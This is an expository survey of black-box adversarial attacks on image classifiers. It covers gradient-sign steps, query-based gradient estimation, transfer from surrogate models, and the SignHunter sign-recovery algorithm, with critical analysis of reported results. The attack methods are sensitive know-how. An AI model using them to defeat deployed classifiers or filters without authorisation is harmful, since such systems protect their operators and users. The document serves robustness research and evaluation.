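# Transferred adversarial examples and gradient-sign attacks on black-box classifiers

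## Attacking a classifier that can only be queried

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that the classifier gets it wrong. People usually don't notice the change. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces these attacks to a 1988 paper, and then to work in 2004 that demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear models in spam filters. Research on the subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently used a model's gradients to find adversarial examples, and one of them showed that deep image networks were vulnerable too. NIST still considers it an open problem to build a model that resists these inputs and stays accurate on ordinary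 ones.

Those 2013 attacks needed the model's weights. An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the model, which means sending it an input and reading the answer. Queries take time and often cost money, so the research described here concerns attacks that use as few of them as possible on such a model, called the target model. An attacker can save queries by estimating only the signs of the gradient's components, not their magnitudes. Another option is to use gradients from a surrogate model, a classifier to which the attacker has full access, because an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. This effect is called transfer. The main evidence comes from image classifiers, much of it from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

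### Loss, gradient and bound

Attacks steer by the loss, written $L(x, y)$, a single number for how badly the classifier does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image, a task that Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write as a constrained maximisation:

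$$x' = \underset{x' :\, \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', y)$$

Some attacks instead use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker then tries to lower this value rather than raise it. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) also uses the margin to test whether an attack has succeeded, since a value below zero means that another class scores higher than the correct one.

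The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, has one entry for each coordinate of the input (one colour value of one pixel). A positive entry means a small increase in that value raises the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate at which the loss changes.

The bound $\epsilon$ limits how far the image may move, and the subscript $p$ determines how that distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once. The $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A value of $\epsilon$ means little without the scale of the pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used $\epsilon = 0.007$ in an ImageNet demonstration. This was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after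 the network had rescaled it; on a scale from 0 to 1, the same step would be about 0.004. Both norms are used to approximate whether two images look the same to a person, and *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) treats the right measure of similarity as an open question.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder and usually takes many more queries.

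### The gradient-sign step

For someone who has the gradient, the simplest attack fits on one line. Goodfellow and colleagues named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Each input coordinate increases by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and decreases by $\epsilon$ where it is negative. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ bound would raise it more.

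Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. The model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ coordinates, and adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$ even though no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$, so it can be large for an image with many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made a shallow classifier err on 99.9% of test images and a deeper network on 89.4%. That $\epsilon$ is a quarter of the pixel range, so the change is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

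A linear approximation is good only near the point where the attacker took the gradient. The natural repair is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ puts the result back inside the bound, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For $\ell_2$, the step uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's signs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR10, both small compared with ImageNet. The runs ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that an attack using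 only gradients would not find much higher ones. PGD became the standard attack, and many attacks on black-box targets keep its loop but replace the gradient with an estimate.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, call the vector of +1 and −1 entries in these formulas "sign bits". They designed their attack, SignHunter, to recover only that vector. These sign bits are the signs of the loss gradient's entries, not the sign bits of a model's stored weights, which a hardware fault can corrupt.

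### What the attacker can see

*SoK* (Suya et al., 2023) sorts black-box settings by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether the attacker can query the target interactively, and the amount and quality of the attacker's auxiliary data.

A white-box attacker has the weights and computes the gradient exactly by backpropagation. A score-based attacker sees the class scores, which are enough to compute the loss of any submitted image but not the gradient. A label-only attacker sees only the top class (papers also call this setting hard-label or decision-based). Almost any change to the image moves the loss a little, so a score-based attacker learns something from almost every query, while a label-only attacker gets the same answer until the image crosses the boundary between two classes. Some services fall between these two settings, returning scores for only their top few classes.

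An attacker can also use a surrogate model, to which they have full access. They run FGSM, PGD or some refinement of them on the surrogate, then present the result to the target. A pure transfer attack needs no interaction with the target while the attacker prepares the image, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) gives as the reason for the interest in such attacks. Success depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target (*Tuning for Two Adversaries*, 2025). Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that a pure transfer attack cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region that the target classifies correctly.

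Researchers disagree about whether a transfer attack made without querying the target counts as a black-box attack. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for attacks in which the attacker may query the target, and call the case without queries "no-box". Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) classify transfer attacks as black-box in *BlackboxBench*.

In practice, attacks combine a surrogate model with queries to the target. An early approach used queries to label training data for the surrogate, so that it would imitate the target. Cheng and colleagues leave the surrogate unchanged and use its gradient as a first estimate of the target's gradient, called a transfer prior, which they then improve with queries.

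### The price of one gradient

An attacker who sees scores can measure the slope of the loss along any direction $v$ by comparing two loss values:

$$v^\top \nabla_x L(x, y) \;\approx\; \frac{L(x + \delta v,\, y) - L(x, y)}{\delta}$$

The left-hand side is the directional derivative, and the method is called finite differences. The approximation holds only if the step $\delta$ is small, but if $\delta$ is too small, rounding error and noise are larger than the difference between the two values.

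To estimate the whole gradient this way, the attacker sets $v$ to each coordinate direction in turn. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in many of these experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 coordinates. One gradient requires 268,204 queries, counting the one for the unchanged image. Chen and colleagues measured on both sides of each point, which is more accurate but raises the count to 536,406. At ten milliseconds a query, the low end of what they report for a single graphics processor, those queries take about an hour and a half. They give the gradient at only one point, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of steps.

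The price of queries can be the tighter limit. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite a commercial classifier that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the cheaper, one-sided gradient estimate would cost more than $640. Chen and colleagues avoided estimating the full gradient by updating small batches of coordinates, starting with the pixels that seemed to matter most, and by searching in a space of fewer dimensions. Their attack worked, but with coordinate-by-coordinate estimation, the number of queries still grows with the size of the image.

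Random directions loosen that tie. The random gradient-free (RGF) estimator, as Cheng and colleagues write it, is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i,\, y) - L(x, y)}{\sigma}\; u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions and $\sigma$ is a small step. Each term measures the slope along one direction and adds that direction to the estimate in proportion. The cost is $q + 1$ queries, and the attacker chooses $q$. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues brought to this problem, is a close relative that draws the directions from a Gaussian distribution and queries both $x + \sigma u_i$ and $x - \sigma u_i$. The attacker then feeds the estimate, or its signs, into PGD.

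Attacks built on these estimates succeed even though the estimates are crude. The error formula that Cheng and colleagues derive implies that $q$ uniformly random directions in $D$ dimensions account on average for a share $q/(D + q - 1)$ of the gradient's squared length, or about 0.02% for 50 directions on an ImageNet image.

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance probably can't do much better than NES with the same queries. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES then comes very close to the least-squares estimate, which is the best available under their assumptions. Saving more queries therefore requires either prior knowledge or estimating less than the full gradient. *Prior Convictions* uses the prior knowledge that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. A surrogate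 can also provide prior knowledge, while an attacker who estimates only the sign bits avoids estimating the full gradient.

### Counting success and queries

The query budget is the largest number of queries that an attack may make for one input. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within both the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ and the query budget. Attackers normally choose images that the target classifies correctly, since the others need no attack. Label-only attacks often begin with a misclassified image far from the original and then reduce the distance, so they succeed if they bring it within $\epsilon$ before the budget runs out.

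Papers report the mean or median number of queries an attack needs. A few images that require many queries can raise the mean substantially but affect the median less. Many papers also average over successful attacks alone, so readers need the failure rate to interpret the result. This practice is one source of dispute about whether comparisons are fair. In *Prior Convictions*, for example, NES needed 1,735 queries on average under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, but that average excludes the 22.2% of its attacks that failed within the 10,000-query budget.

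The results in the NES paper give a sense of how much each level of feedback helps an attacker. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05, using 1,000 images for the first two rows below and 100 for the last.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
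| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Removing the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. These 2018 figures are for the harder, targeted task, and query counts have fallen a long way since. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, says that strong score-based attacks can need only dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. This comes from its survey of related work, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the gap between the two kinds of attack remains even though both now need far fewer queries.

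## Why the signs of the gradient are nearly enough

Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the best single step depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, so an attacker can ignore their magnitudes. An attacker who gets many of the signs wrong can still raise the loss.

### The best step and the cost of wrong signs

Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$ and $\delta$ for the change to the image. For small changes,

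$$L(x + \delta,\, y) - L(x, y) \;\approx\; g^\top \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The $\ell_\infty$ bound lets each $\delta_i$ take any value from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The largest possible value of $g_i \delta_i$ is $\epsilon |g_i|$, which the attacker gets by moving coordinate $i$ the full distance in the direction of its sign. The best step and its gain are therefore

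$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top \delta^* = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the entries' absolute values. A coordinate with a tiny gradient entry adds little to the gain, but the attacker still does best to move it all the way, because doing so takes nothing from the others.

Now suppose the attacker gets each sign right with probability $p$, regardless of the size of the entry. Each coordinate then adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ with probability $p$ and subtracts it with probability $1 - p$, so the expected gain is

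$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top \delta\big] = (2p - 1)\,\epsilon \|g\|_1$$

Guessing the signs at random ($p = 0.5$) gains nothing on average. Getting 60% of them right gives a fifth of the maximum gain, and 75% gives half. On a large image the gain stays very close to this average because the random errors mostly cancel. For an ImageNet image with 268,203 coordinates and normally distributed gradient entries, the standard deviation of the gain is about 0.2% of the maximum.

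The formula holds only if the sign errors are unrelated to the sizes of the entries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write the gain without that assumption, as the total size of the entries with correct signs minus the total size of those with wrong signs. Two sign vectors with the same number of errors can therefore gain very different amounts. This helps attackers who estimate the gradient from random directions a little, because they are slightly more likely to get the sign right on a large entry than on a small one. With 50 random directions on an ImageNet image, and again assuming normally distributed entries, an attacker gets only about 50.4% of the signs right. The formula gives 0.9% of the maximum gain, but the attacker gets about 1.4%. Such attacks take many steps because each step still gains very little.

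### One-step attacks with mostly random signs

Ilyas and colleagues tested how many wrong signs a one-step attack can tolerate. They computed the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct signs on $k$ percent of the coordinates, set the rest to +1 or −1 at random, and took one FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.05$. With $k = 20$ and the coordinates chosen at random, the classifier got more than 60% of 1,000 random images wrong.

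The figure of 20% understates how many signs were correct. Half of the random signs are also right by chance, which brings the total to about 60%. By the formula above, this gives a fifth of the maximum gain, which for a linear loss equals the gain from a perfect FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The attack could work with so many wrong signs because the bound was large for a classifier with no defence.

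Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on ImageNet in a different software framework and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR10. Their bounds were 0.3 for MNIST, 12 on a 0–255 pixel scale for CIFAR10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. They drew 1,000 images from each dataset but counted only those that the model classified correctly before the attack, which left 987 for MNIST, 962 for CIFAR10 and 792 for ImageNet. This makes the most difference on ImageNet, where the model was already wrong on about one image in five. Ilyas and colleagues describe their rate as a share of 1,000 random images, so it may include some that the model already misclassified.

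The misclassification rate also depends on which signs are correct. Both groups tested keeping the correct signs on randomly chosen coordinates ("random-k") and on the coordinates with the largest gradient entries ("top-k"). Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that correct signs on the top 30% of coordinates were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70% on all three datasets.

With $k = 30$, both top-k and random-k get about 65% of the signs right, but top-k gains much more. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest 30% in magnitude are those more than about 1.04 standard deviations from zero, and they account for $e^{-1.04^2/2}$, or about 58%, of the $\ell_1$ norm. The contributions from the random signs on the remaining coordinates cancel on average, so top-k gets about 58% of the maximum gain and random-k gets 30%. An attacker who can only query the target doesn't know in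 advance which entries are largest, so the 70% result shows how effective well-placed signs can be but doesn't establish what an attacker can achieve with a given number of queries.

### What discarding the sizes costs under an ℓ2 bound

Under the $\ell_2$ bound, moving one coordinate leaves less room to move the others. The best step now follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$, and gains $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, where $\|g\|_2$ is the gradient's Euclidean length. A sign vector of the same length moves each of the $D$ coordinates by $\epsilon/\sqrt{D}$ and gains $\epsilon\|g\|_1/\sqrt{D}$. The ratio of the two gains is

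$$\cos\big(\mathrm{sign}(g),\, g\big) = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the sign vector and the gradient, which measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It equals 1 when all the gradient's entries have the same size, and falls as a few large entries dominate. For normally distributed entries it is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so the sign step loses about a fifth of the available gain.

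Real gradients may be less even than that. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports an average cosine of 0.64 over 1,000 ImageNet images, using the combined gradient of three networks. At that value the sign step loses more than a third of the gain under an $\ell_2$ bound. But Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the entries were concentrated in size, which would favour the sign step. They studied different models and a different attack goal, so both findings could be right, but 0.80 is best treated as a rough guide.

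In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's noisy-sign experiment, misclassification rates on MNIST and CIFAR10 were much lower under $\ell_2$ bounds than under $\ell_\infty$ bounds. On CIFAR10, even an FGSM step with every sign correct failed on 32% of images. Keeping only the signs changes the step's direction, but this explains only part of the drop, because the $\ell_2$ bounds were also much tighter for a step that moves every coordinate equally. The sign step could move each MNIST pixel by about 0.11, compared with 0.3 in the $\ell_\infty$ experiment, and each CIFAR10 value by about 2.3, compared with 12.

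### Should transfer attacks drop the sign function?

Measuring the sizes of gradient entries through queries costs money, but an attacker with a surrogate can compute the sizes on the surrogate instead. Most transfer attacks still discard them by taking the sign of the gradient at every step. Several groups have argued that this makes the resulting images transfer less well.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that FGSM images transferred worse than images made by a step along the gradient itself. The comparison held the root-mean-square size of the change equal, which amounts to an $\ell_2$ limit. The sign step should transfer worse under that limit, so the result doesn't settle whether the signs are nearly enough for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

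Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, make the case for $\ell_\infty$ attacks that take several steps. Their starting point is I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM $T$ times with a step of $\epsilon/T$. To first order, a step $\delta_t$ raises the loss by

$$\|\delta_t\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos(\delta_t, g_t)$$

so of two steps with the same Euclidean length, the one along the gradient gains more. This holds only until coordinates start to reach the bound. The attack then clips them, which bends the step away from the gradient, and from there Cheng, Song and colleagues offer a qualitative argument that the clipped step still follows the gradient better than the signs do.

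Any advantage from keeping the sizes of the gradient's components must come from the curvature of the loss or from differences between the surrogate and the target. If the loss were linear, $T$ sign steps of $\epsilon/T$ would end exactly at $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and no other point within the bound would have a higher loss.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested the first possibility in a white-box setting, where there is no second model. They attacked a CIFAR10 classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. After seven steps of ordinary PGD, which uses signs, the classifier was still right on 43.19% of images. Replacing the signs with the raw gradient made the attack slightly worse, leaving 44.54%. Yang and colleagues blame this on clipping at each step, which erases differences in size, and on many pixels moving only slightly.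 Only 59.1% of pixels ended at the bound, against 86.9% with signs. When they kept an unclipped running total of the raw-gradient steps and clipped it only to compute the gradient and the final image, accuracy fell to 42.88%, about 0.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary PGD.

The reported gains are much larger for transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues' staircase method multiplies the sign of each gradient entry by a positive weight that depends on the entry's rank by size. With two groups, the smaller half of the entries get a weight of 0.5 and the larger half get 1.5. The experiments used 64 groups, which raised the cosine similarity with the surrogate's gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. In targeted attacks on ImageNet models that the attacker had not used as surrogates, the method raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points for ordinary models and 12.8 for defended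 ones.

These averages combine very different results for the attacks to which Zhang and colleagues added the staircase. The success rate rose from 10.5% to 21.4% for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. It rose only from 3.6% to 3.8% for MI-FGSM, a common attack that adds momentum (a running sum of past gradients) before taking the sign.

Cheng, Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in untargeted attacks. They tried two ways of scaling the raw gradient. The first gives the step the same length as the sign step, so any difference comes from direction alone. It raised the transfer success of I-FGSM against ordinary models by 9.8 points on average but did not noticeably improve MI-FGSM. The second lets the length vary and produced larger gains of 18.7 points for I-FGSM and 3.3 for MI-FGSM.

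There are two reasons to be more cautious about the second set of gains. First, Cheng, Song and colleagues chose the scale by trying many values and comparing success on the black-box models, which an attacker making no queries could not do. Second, some of the improvement could come from a longer step, which the sign method could also use. For ordinary models, their chosen scale moves more than half of the coordinates further per step than the sign method does. If the entries are normally distributed, the whole step is about 1.7 times as long before clipping.

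In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to the staircase because sorting the entries slows the attack, although Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown almost negligible. Han and colleagues instead compress the sizes of the entries with a logarithm and a smooth curve. A gradient of $(0.8,\ 10^{-8})$, which the sign function turns into $(1, 1)$, becomes $(1.46,\ 0.54)$. Transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 44.3% with MI-FGSM to 82.0% with the new attack, but the new attack also averages the gradient over several randomly shifted copies of the image, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

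A later benchmark helps separate them. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran many transfer attacks in the same setting, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 16/255. Their published averages include ResNet-50 itself, on which all the attacks below succeeded more than 99% of the time. The averages in this table cover only the other seven ordinary models and five defences.

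| Attack | How it sets the step | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Signs | 21.7% |
| Staircase I-FGSM | Signs weighted by rank | 25.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum, then signs | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | Adaptive momentum, then a smooth curve (tanh) | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adaptive momentum and step size, no signs | 34.9% |
| SMI-FGRM (Han and colleagues) | Sampling, momentum and rescaled sizes | 50.1% |
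| EMI-FGSM | Sampling and momentum, then signs | 50.9% |

The staircase still beats plain I-FGSM by four points. Among the attacks with momentum, however, dropping the sign function makes little difference. One alternative does slightly worse than MI-FGSM and the other slightly better. In the last two rows, EMI-FGSM does as well as Han and colleagues' attack. Both average gradients from several sampled points, but EMI-FGSM keeps the sign function, so most of the improvement of Han and colleagues' attack over MI-FGSM probably comes from sampling rather than from keeping the sizes of the gradient's components.

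Wang, Ge and colleagues single out two newer attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, that fail to beat an older one that keeps the sign function. They take this as evidence of unfair comparisons in the field. Their table does not include the non-sign method of Cheng, Song and colleagues, so that method's larger gains have not yet been checked in this shared setting.

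## How SignHunter recovers sign bits from loss values

An attacker who sees only the target's loss has to find the sign bits through queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter attack submits images in which every coordinate has moved by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and keeps the pattern of signs with the highest loss so far.

### Flipping smaller and smaller blocks

Let $n$ be the number of coordinates and $s$ the current guess at the sign bits. The search runs as follows.

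1. Start from any sign vector, such as all +1.
2. Flip every sign at once. Undo the flip if the loss falls below the best value so far.
3. Flip the first half of the coordinates under the same rule, then the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single coordinates.

The attack stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. Each flip uses one query, and a full pass takes $2n - 1$ flips if $n$ is a power of two.

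The method relies on what Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability: each coordinate adds its own term to the gain $\epsilon \sum_i s_i g_i$. Flipping the signs in a block $B$ therefore changes the sum by

$$-2\sum_{i \in B} s_i g_i$$

The flip helps if the block was contributing a negative amount. Later flips in other blocks can't turn that into a bad decision.

For the gradient $g = (3, 1, 2, -1, -2, -3, 1, -1)$, the highest value of $\sum_i s_i g_i$ that any sign vector $s$ can reach is 14, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. SignHunter starts with all signs at +1, which gives 0. Flipping all eight signs also gives 0, and SignHunter keeps the flip because the value hasn't fallen. Flipping the first four back to +1 then gives $3 + 1 + 2 - 1 + 2 + 3 - 1 + 1 = 10$. Trying the other 13 flips raises the value to 14.

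| Block length | Value after each flip in turn | Flips kept | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | the only one (a tie) | 0 |
| 4 | 10, 0 | 1st | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 0, 10 | 4th (a tie) | 10 |
| 1 | 4, 8, 6, 12, 8, 6, 10, 14 | 4th and 8th | 14 |

At block length 2, flipping the seventh and eighth signs together corrects the seventh but makes the eighth wrong, so the value stays at 10 until SignHunter can flip the eighth sign alone.

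There is a formula for the best value at the end of each row. Once SignHunter has tried every block of a given length, no block contributes a negative amount, so

$$\sum_i s_i g_i = \sum_{\text{blocks } b} \Big| \sum_{i \in b} s^{0}_i g_i \Big|$$

where $s^0$ is the starting vector. In the example the two halves sum to 5 and −5, which gives 10. The four pairs sum to 4, 1, −5 and 0, which gives 10 again. Splitting a block can raise the total but never lower it, and with single coordinates the total is the $\ell_1$ norm. The formula also shows when the early flips do well: with a start of all +1, a block contributes a lot if most of its gradient entries share a sign.

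An attacker could find the same signs by flipping one coordinate at a time, which takes $n + 1$ queries, or nine in the example. A full pass of SignHunter takes nearly twice as many, but it gains much more early on. In the example, two single flips would have left the value at 0. Since an attack can succeed with many wrong signs, the early gain usually matters more than the extra queries.

### The guarantee and its condition

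By the end of a full pass, SignHunter has flipped the sign of each coordinate individually. If the loss is linear, these flips determine every sign, and the final image is the one FGSM would make with the true gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly state this as a theorem: after $2^{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1}$ queries, SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM.

The SignHunter paper gives about $2n$ as the number of queries needed to recover every sign, or 536,406 for an Inception-v3 image, which has 268,203 coordinates. The theorem's formula rounds $n$ up to a power of two, and because 268,203 is just above a power of two, the formula gives nearly double that figure. Both numbers are far above a realistic query limit. With 10,000 queries on such an image, SignHunter can only get down to testing blocks of 33 coordinates, so its ImageNet results depend on how good the partly recovered sign vector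 is.

The theorem also assumes that finite differences measure the directional derivative accurately, or at least rank the sign vectors in the right order. Finite differences are accurate for small steps, but SignHunter's step is the whole bound $\epsilon$. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly chose this step so that every query also tests a candidate adversarial example and the attacker has no step size to tune. But the loss can curve over that distance. Flipping one sign bit compares two corners of the permitted region, $2\epsilon$ apart in one coordinate, and the corner with the higher loss may not match the sign of the gradient at the original image.

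This mismatch doesn't necessarily hurt the attacker, who needs a high loss at distance $\epsilon$, not the gradient itself. On CIFAR10 under the $\ell_2$ bound, SignHunter failed on 21% of images, while FGSM failed on 32% even with every sign correct. SignHunter's successful attacks took 692 queries on average, far fewer than the roughly 6,000 in a full pass. So for some images it probably found sign patterns that worked better than the gradient's own.

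If a full pass ends without success, SignHunter starts again from the current image. On the second pass, clipping keeps a coordinate that is already at $+\epsilon$ in place if the new step is positive, but a negative step only returns it to its original value. The search therefore no longer tests the corners of the region, and in one MNIST experiment the loss dipped after every pass. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly suggest doubling the step to $2\epsilon$ on later passes but didn't test this.

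### Why the loss can't count wrong signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's case for estimating signs alone begins with an idealised problem. Suppose that an oracle returned the exact number of wrong signs in any vector the attacker submitted. This number is the Hamming distance between the vector and the true sign bits. Each answer is one of $n + 1$ values, so $m$ answers can tell apart at most $(n+1)^m$ sign vectors. There are $2^n$ possible vectors, and therefore

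$$m \ge \frac{n}{\log_2(n+1)}$$

The lower bound on the number of queries comes from a 2012 paper by Vaishampayan. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly add that $n$ queries are always enough, because each distance gives one linear equation in the unknown signs. For an Inception-v3 image, the lower bound is about 14,900 queries, compared with 268,204 to estimate the full gradient by finite differences.

The preprint overstates this by presenting it as a guaranteed saving in queries. A lower bound means that no attack can use fewer queries, but an attacker may not be able to get close to it. Even the ideal figure exceeds the 10,000 queries that most of these experiments allow.

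A real target returns scores, from which the attacker can compute the loss but not the number of wrong signs. If every gradient entry had the same size $a$, a vector with $h$ wrong signs out of $n$ would have a directional derivative of $a(n - 2h)$, and the attacker could solve for $h$. When the entries differ in size, vectors with different numbers of wrong signs can have the same directional derivative. In the eight-coordinate example, the vector with a directional derivative of 10 had two wrong signs, both on entries of size 1. A vector with one wrong sign, on an entry of size 2, also has a directional derivative of 10.

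Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to correct for this by measuring a sample of the gradient entries and using their average sizes to convert loss values into approximate counts. In a test with 80 coordinates, 20 of them in the sample, an existing search strategy for Hamming oracles found every sign in 22 queries when all the entries had the same size. When the entries had just two different sizes, it used 51 queries and got four signs wrong. They also designed a search over all $2^n$ sign vectors with a proven limit on its error, but it was slow in practice. SignHunter's task is easier than that of either method because it only has to determine which of two sign vectors gives the higher loss.

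### Results on undefended classifiers

The main experiment ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. It compared SignHunter with NES and two other methods. One of these, ZO-SignSGD, also estimates the gradient from random directions, but then steps along only the signs of the estimate. It therefore uses queries to estimate magnitudes that it then discards.

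Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next and gives all the pixels in a tile the same value. On ImageNet, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran it with a grid of 50 by 50 tiles for each of three colour channels, so it had to estimate 7,500 numbers, while SignHunter had to estimate 268,203 signs.

Each cell below gives the failure rate and then the mean number of queries per successful attack.

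| Test | SignHunter | Bandits | NES | ZO-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0%, 11 | 68%, 328 | 63%, 235 | 63%, 157 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 4%, 1,064 | 59%, 673 | 63%, 361 | 75%, 881 |
| CIFAR10, $\ell_\infty$ | 7%, 121 | 95%, 432 | 37%, 313 | 37%, 161 |
| CIFAR10, $\ell_2$ | 21%, 692 | 39%, 1,202 | 67%, 497 | 80%, 528 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 2%, 579 | 7%, 1,010 | 26%, 1,536 | 23%, 1,055 |
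| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 23%, 1,986 | 11%, 1,636 | 42%, 1,394 | 52%, 931 |

The most striking result is on MNIST under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, where SignHunter needs an average of 12 queries according to Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's text (their table gives slightly fewer). After 12 queries, SignHunter is still working with eighths of the image, which are bands three or four rows high. An attacker therefore needs to know very little about this classifier's gradient, because choosing one sign for each of a few wide bands is enough. However, the bound is 0.3, so people can plainly see the perturbation.

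In *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, the version published at ICLR 2020, O'Reilly and Al-Dujaili report that SignHunter was 3.8 times less prone to failure and used 2.5 times fewer queries than "the best combination" of the other algorithms. The first figure comes from the table, where the best rival in each row fails on 36% of images on average and SignHunter fails on 9.5%. For the second, the preprint counts each failed attack as using the full 10,000 queries. On that basis, SignHunter uses about 1,600 queries per image and the rival with the fewest queries in each row uses about 4,200, a ratio slightly above the reported 2.5.

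Nearly all of this advantage comes from the two small-image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. On ImageNet, averaged over the two bounds, SignHunter failed on 12.5% of images and Bandits on 9%, and Bandits used slightly fewer queries. The competing attacks' results on small images also look suspiciously poor. Three established attacks failed on most images against an undefended MNIST classifier, even with a generous bound and 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR10, Bandits failed on 95% of images under the $\ell_\infty$ bound but on only 39% under an $\ell_2$ bound that was much tighter for most purposes.

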